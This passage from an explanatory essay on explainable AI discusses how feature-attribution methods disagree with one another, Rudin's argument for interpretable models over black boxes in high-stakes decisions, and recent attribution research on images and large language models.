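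They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. How much these methods disagreed varied a great deal with the data:

- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- For a network trained on records of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on at least some of the defendants.
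- For photographs divided into large patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95. For individual pixels, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

The comparison on the defendant data used the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. The higher score for feature agreement than for the other measures is therefore weak evidence that the methods agreed.

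Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure contributions relative to a baseline. Both answers can be correct, as in the linear model 10a + b, so this disagreement isn't evidence that either method has failed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and they want researchers to report the baseline and other assumptions along with the scores.

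Practitioners don't seem to choose this way, though it would be reasonable. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and almost a quarter were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

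Of the 14 who met such disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them ("no clear answer to me"), and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that percentage refers to 12 of these 14 people, so it isn't a finding about the profession.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is the most worrying habit, even if the exact share of people who do it is uncertain. Attributions are meant to help catch a model doing something unexpected. Someone who runs several methods and keeps the most sensible-looking explanation is likely to discard the one that would have revealed the fault.

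One response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets the developer control the amount of disagreement during training, and treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks. Agreement does not make the scores correct, since all the popular methods would assign importance to the suppressor x₂.

A single method can give different attributions when a network is retrained. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, found that attribution maps from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. In a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim to prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one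 is a linear function of another. The patient record with both Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures shows why this is plausible, since a ranking that never changes will be wrong about some of the retrained networks. As a remedy, they propose averaging SHAP scores over many models.

### Rudin's argument

Much of this trouble comes from trying to explain a model that nobody can interpret directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and banks should use interpretable models instead.

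She begins by arguing that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has no good reason to trust any of it.

This argument is convincing for explanations that are themselves models, such as LIME's linear fit or a set of rules that imitates a bail model, but less convincing for Integrated Gradients or SHAP. Their scores are not meant to reproduce the model, just as an average is not meant to reproduce the data, and an average can be exactly right. Users go wrong in what they infer from the scores, as with f and g. Rudin herself suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would avoid part of the problem.

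Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that their model could have used race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computed without it, because race is correlated with age and criminal history. The law students' bail model showed that an explanation could also leave out race when the model used it.

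She adds that explanations often leave out too much. In one of her examples, a saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog. A map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. *Signal or noise?* raises the same problem with heart traces. If a map highlights the T-wave, one part of each heartbeat, the reason could be its height, its shape or its timing, and a cardiologist would need to know which.

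Rudin argues that black boxes also cause practical problems. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it at once in a model they could read. COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers per defendant. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record.

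None of this would matter much if interpretable models made far more mistakes. The premise that carries most of the weight is therefore that they usually don't, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Rudin's best-known evidence is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
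2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that reduces error by at least one percentage point. It finds the best possible list without trying every list, and took under a minute on these data. The list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

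Matching COMPAS is weak evidence for interpretable models, because experts designed it by hand and it may be a mediocre predictor. Rudin has better evidence from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize. In her own project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions considerably.

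Krishna and colleagues collected similar evidence while studying something else. They trained four kinds of model on two of the same kinds of data. The table gives the share of test cases each model got right. On the defendant data, the models predicted the risk category that COMPAS had assigned.

| Model | Defendants | German loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Boosted decision trees | 83% | 69% |
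| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the simplest model, did as well as the neural network on the defendants and slightly better on the loans. The loan test set had only 200 applicants, so differences of a few points there could easily be chance, but nothing in the table suggests that logistic regression performs much worse.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. She calls the set of models that predict a dataset about equally well the Rashomon set. Different algorithms often produce very different models with similar accuracy, which suggests that this set is often large. A large and varied set probably includes a simple model. She presents the argument as a theory to test. If it is right, there may also be several equally accurate rule lists that treat the same defendant differently.

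Cynthia Rudin proposed that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since a company with an advantage in accuracy could easily show it. She expected resistance mainly because a company can't charge for each use of a four-line rule that anyone can copy.

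### Images and text

Rules about individual pixels would be useless, so for images Rudin relies on a different kind of interpretable model. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues gave an image network a layer that compares parts of the picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, the network might find that its head resembles the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and its throat that of another. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get the species' score. The reader therefore sees the actual last step of the computation, and Rudin reports that adding the layer left accuracy about the same.

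This improves on a heatmap, but it makes only the last step readable. A deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and the reader cannot see whether the score depends on colour, shape or the blurred leaves behind the bird. Self-explaining networks had the same problem with concepts learned from images. The claim that models can be interpretable with little loss of accuracy is also easier to support when less interpretability is required, and a model with an unreadable similarity score is much less interpretable than four rules about age and prior offences.

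A linear model with one weight per word can sort documents into a few categories, and people can read at least part of it, although it ignores word order and, with tens of thousands of words, would be too long for anyone to read in full. Some projects can also turn text, such as the free-text repair tickets in the electricity grid data, into ordinary columns. But no rule list or scoring system can translate a contract or answer open questions about it. Rudin wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. She had worked mainly on tabular problems, however, and her examples from criminal justice and credit do not show that a readable model could replace a large language model.

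### Replies to Rudin

Jacovi and Goldberg held that explanations can be useful without being perfect, which answers the argument that an explanation with any errors deserves no trust. People already apply this standard to other tools, such as blood tests, which doctors use even though they are sometimes wrong. But doctors know roughly how often a blood test is wrong. There is no equivalent figure for explanations of deep networks, because the available tests of faithfulness are too unreliable to provide one.

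Defenders can also point out that readable models are easy to misread. Haufe and colleagues note that even a model as simple as x₁ − x₂, with its weights in plain view, will lead people to conclude wrongly that x₂ carries information about y. They grant that a model with few features leaves less to investigate. Lipton's warning about the size of models and the experiments on apartment prices also support the defenders.

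These replies weaken the claim that readable models lead to better decisions, but they don't refute most of Rudin's argument. Neither is a reason to prefer a black box when a readable model is just as accurate. Someone who misreads a readable model is wrong about the world, which a person with the right data can correct, while someone relying on a post-hoc explanation may also be wrong about the model.

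Some companies defend black boxes by arguing that people would game a model they could read. Rudin answers that a good model should reward gaming, because someone who improves their credit score should also become a safer borrower. This argument holds only if the features cause the outcome. In fraud detection they are only signs of it, so a criminal who learns them can avoid them and continue committing fraud.

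The need to examine existing systems is a stronger reason to keep post-hoc methods. A regulator who wants to know how a bank's model treated last year's applicants cannot find out by building a better model. Rudin herself thought that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that one network detected pneumonia partly from the word "portable" printed on X-rays. The later experiments with hospital tags support this view only partly, because the maps highlighted visible tags but also gave false alarms.

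### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Feature attribution remains the dominant form of explainable AI, according to Haufe and colleagues. Demand for it continues partly because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the people who deploy them interpret the output and use it appropriately.

In science and medicine, researchers use attributions mostly to report which measurements a model relies on, as in the 2026 studies of students' answers and bladder cancer patients. Some combine several methods. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* uses SHAP together with counterfactual explanations, which change a patient's record until the predicted diagnosis changes. The measurements that most often had to change included those that had already ranked highly. This agreement makes the ranking less likely to be a quirk of one method, but it doesn't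 rule out suppressors, because counterfactual explanations pick them up too.

Developers also use attributions to trace faults back to the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) measure how strongly each training image influenced a given prediction by comparing how that image and the one being classified would change the network's weights in training. They then compute the gradient of that influence with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a saliency map of the training image instead of the classified one. If a training photograph contains a person and a dog, the map highlights the person when the classified image shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

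This could help with faults that ordinary attribution misses. If a network has learned to rely on a hospital tag, the map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight one, but the tag may show up in the maps of the training images from which the network learned this. Bacha and George report that their method revealed similar shortcuts, in which a network relied on a small patch, and identified training images that had caused particular mistakes. A developer still has to recognise that the highlighted patch should not matter.

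Large language models are much harder to explain with a list of scores. They write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own attribution over all the text before it. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt has at least 200,000 scores. Users also tend to ask where the model learned something or how it reached a conclusion, and scores for the words of the prompt show neither. To trace where a model learned something, Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated in 2023 how much individual tokens in the training text influenced its output.

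Researchers have also applied attribution to a model's internal features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing parts of it with a more readable stand-in, whose features often correspond to recognisable ideas. They then computed how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas contributed to the answer "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

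That check is the kind of direct query Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it is better evidence than the scores alone. Rudin's first objection still applies, because the stand-in sometimes computes something different from the model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
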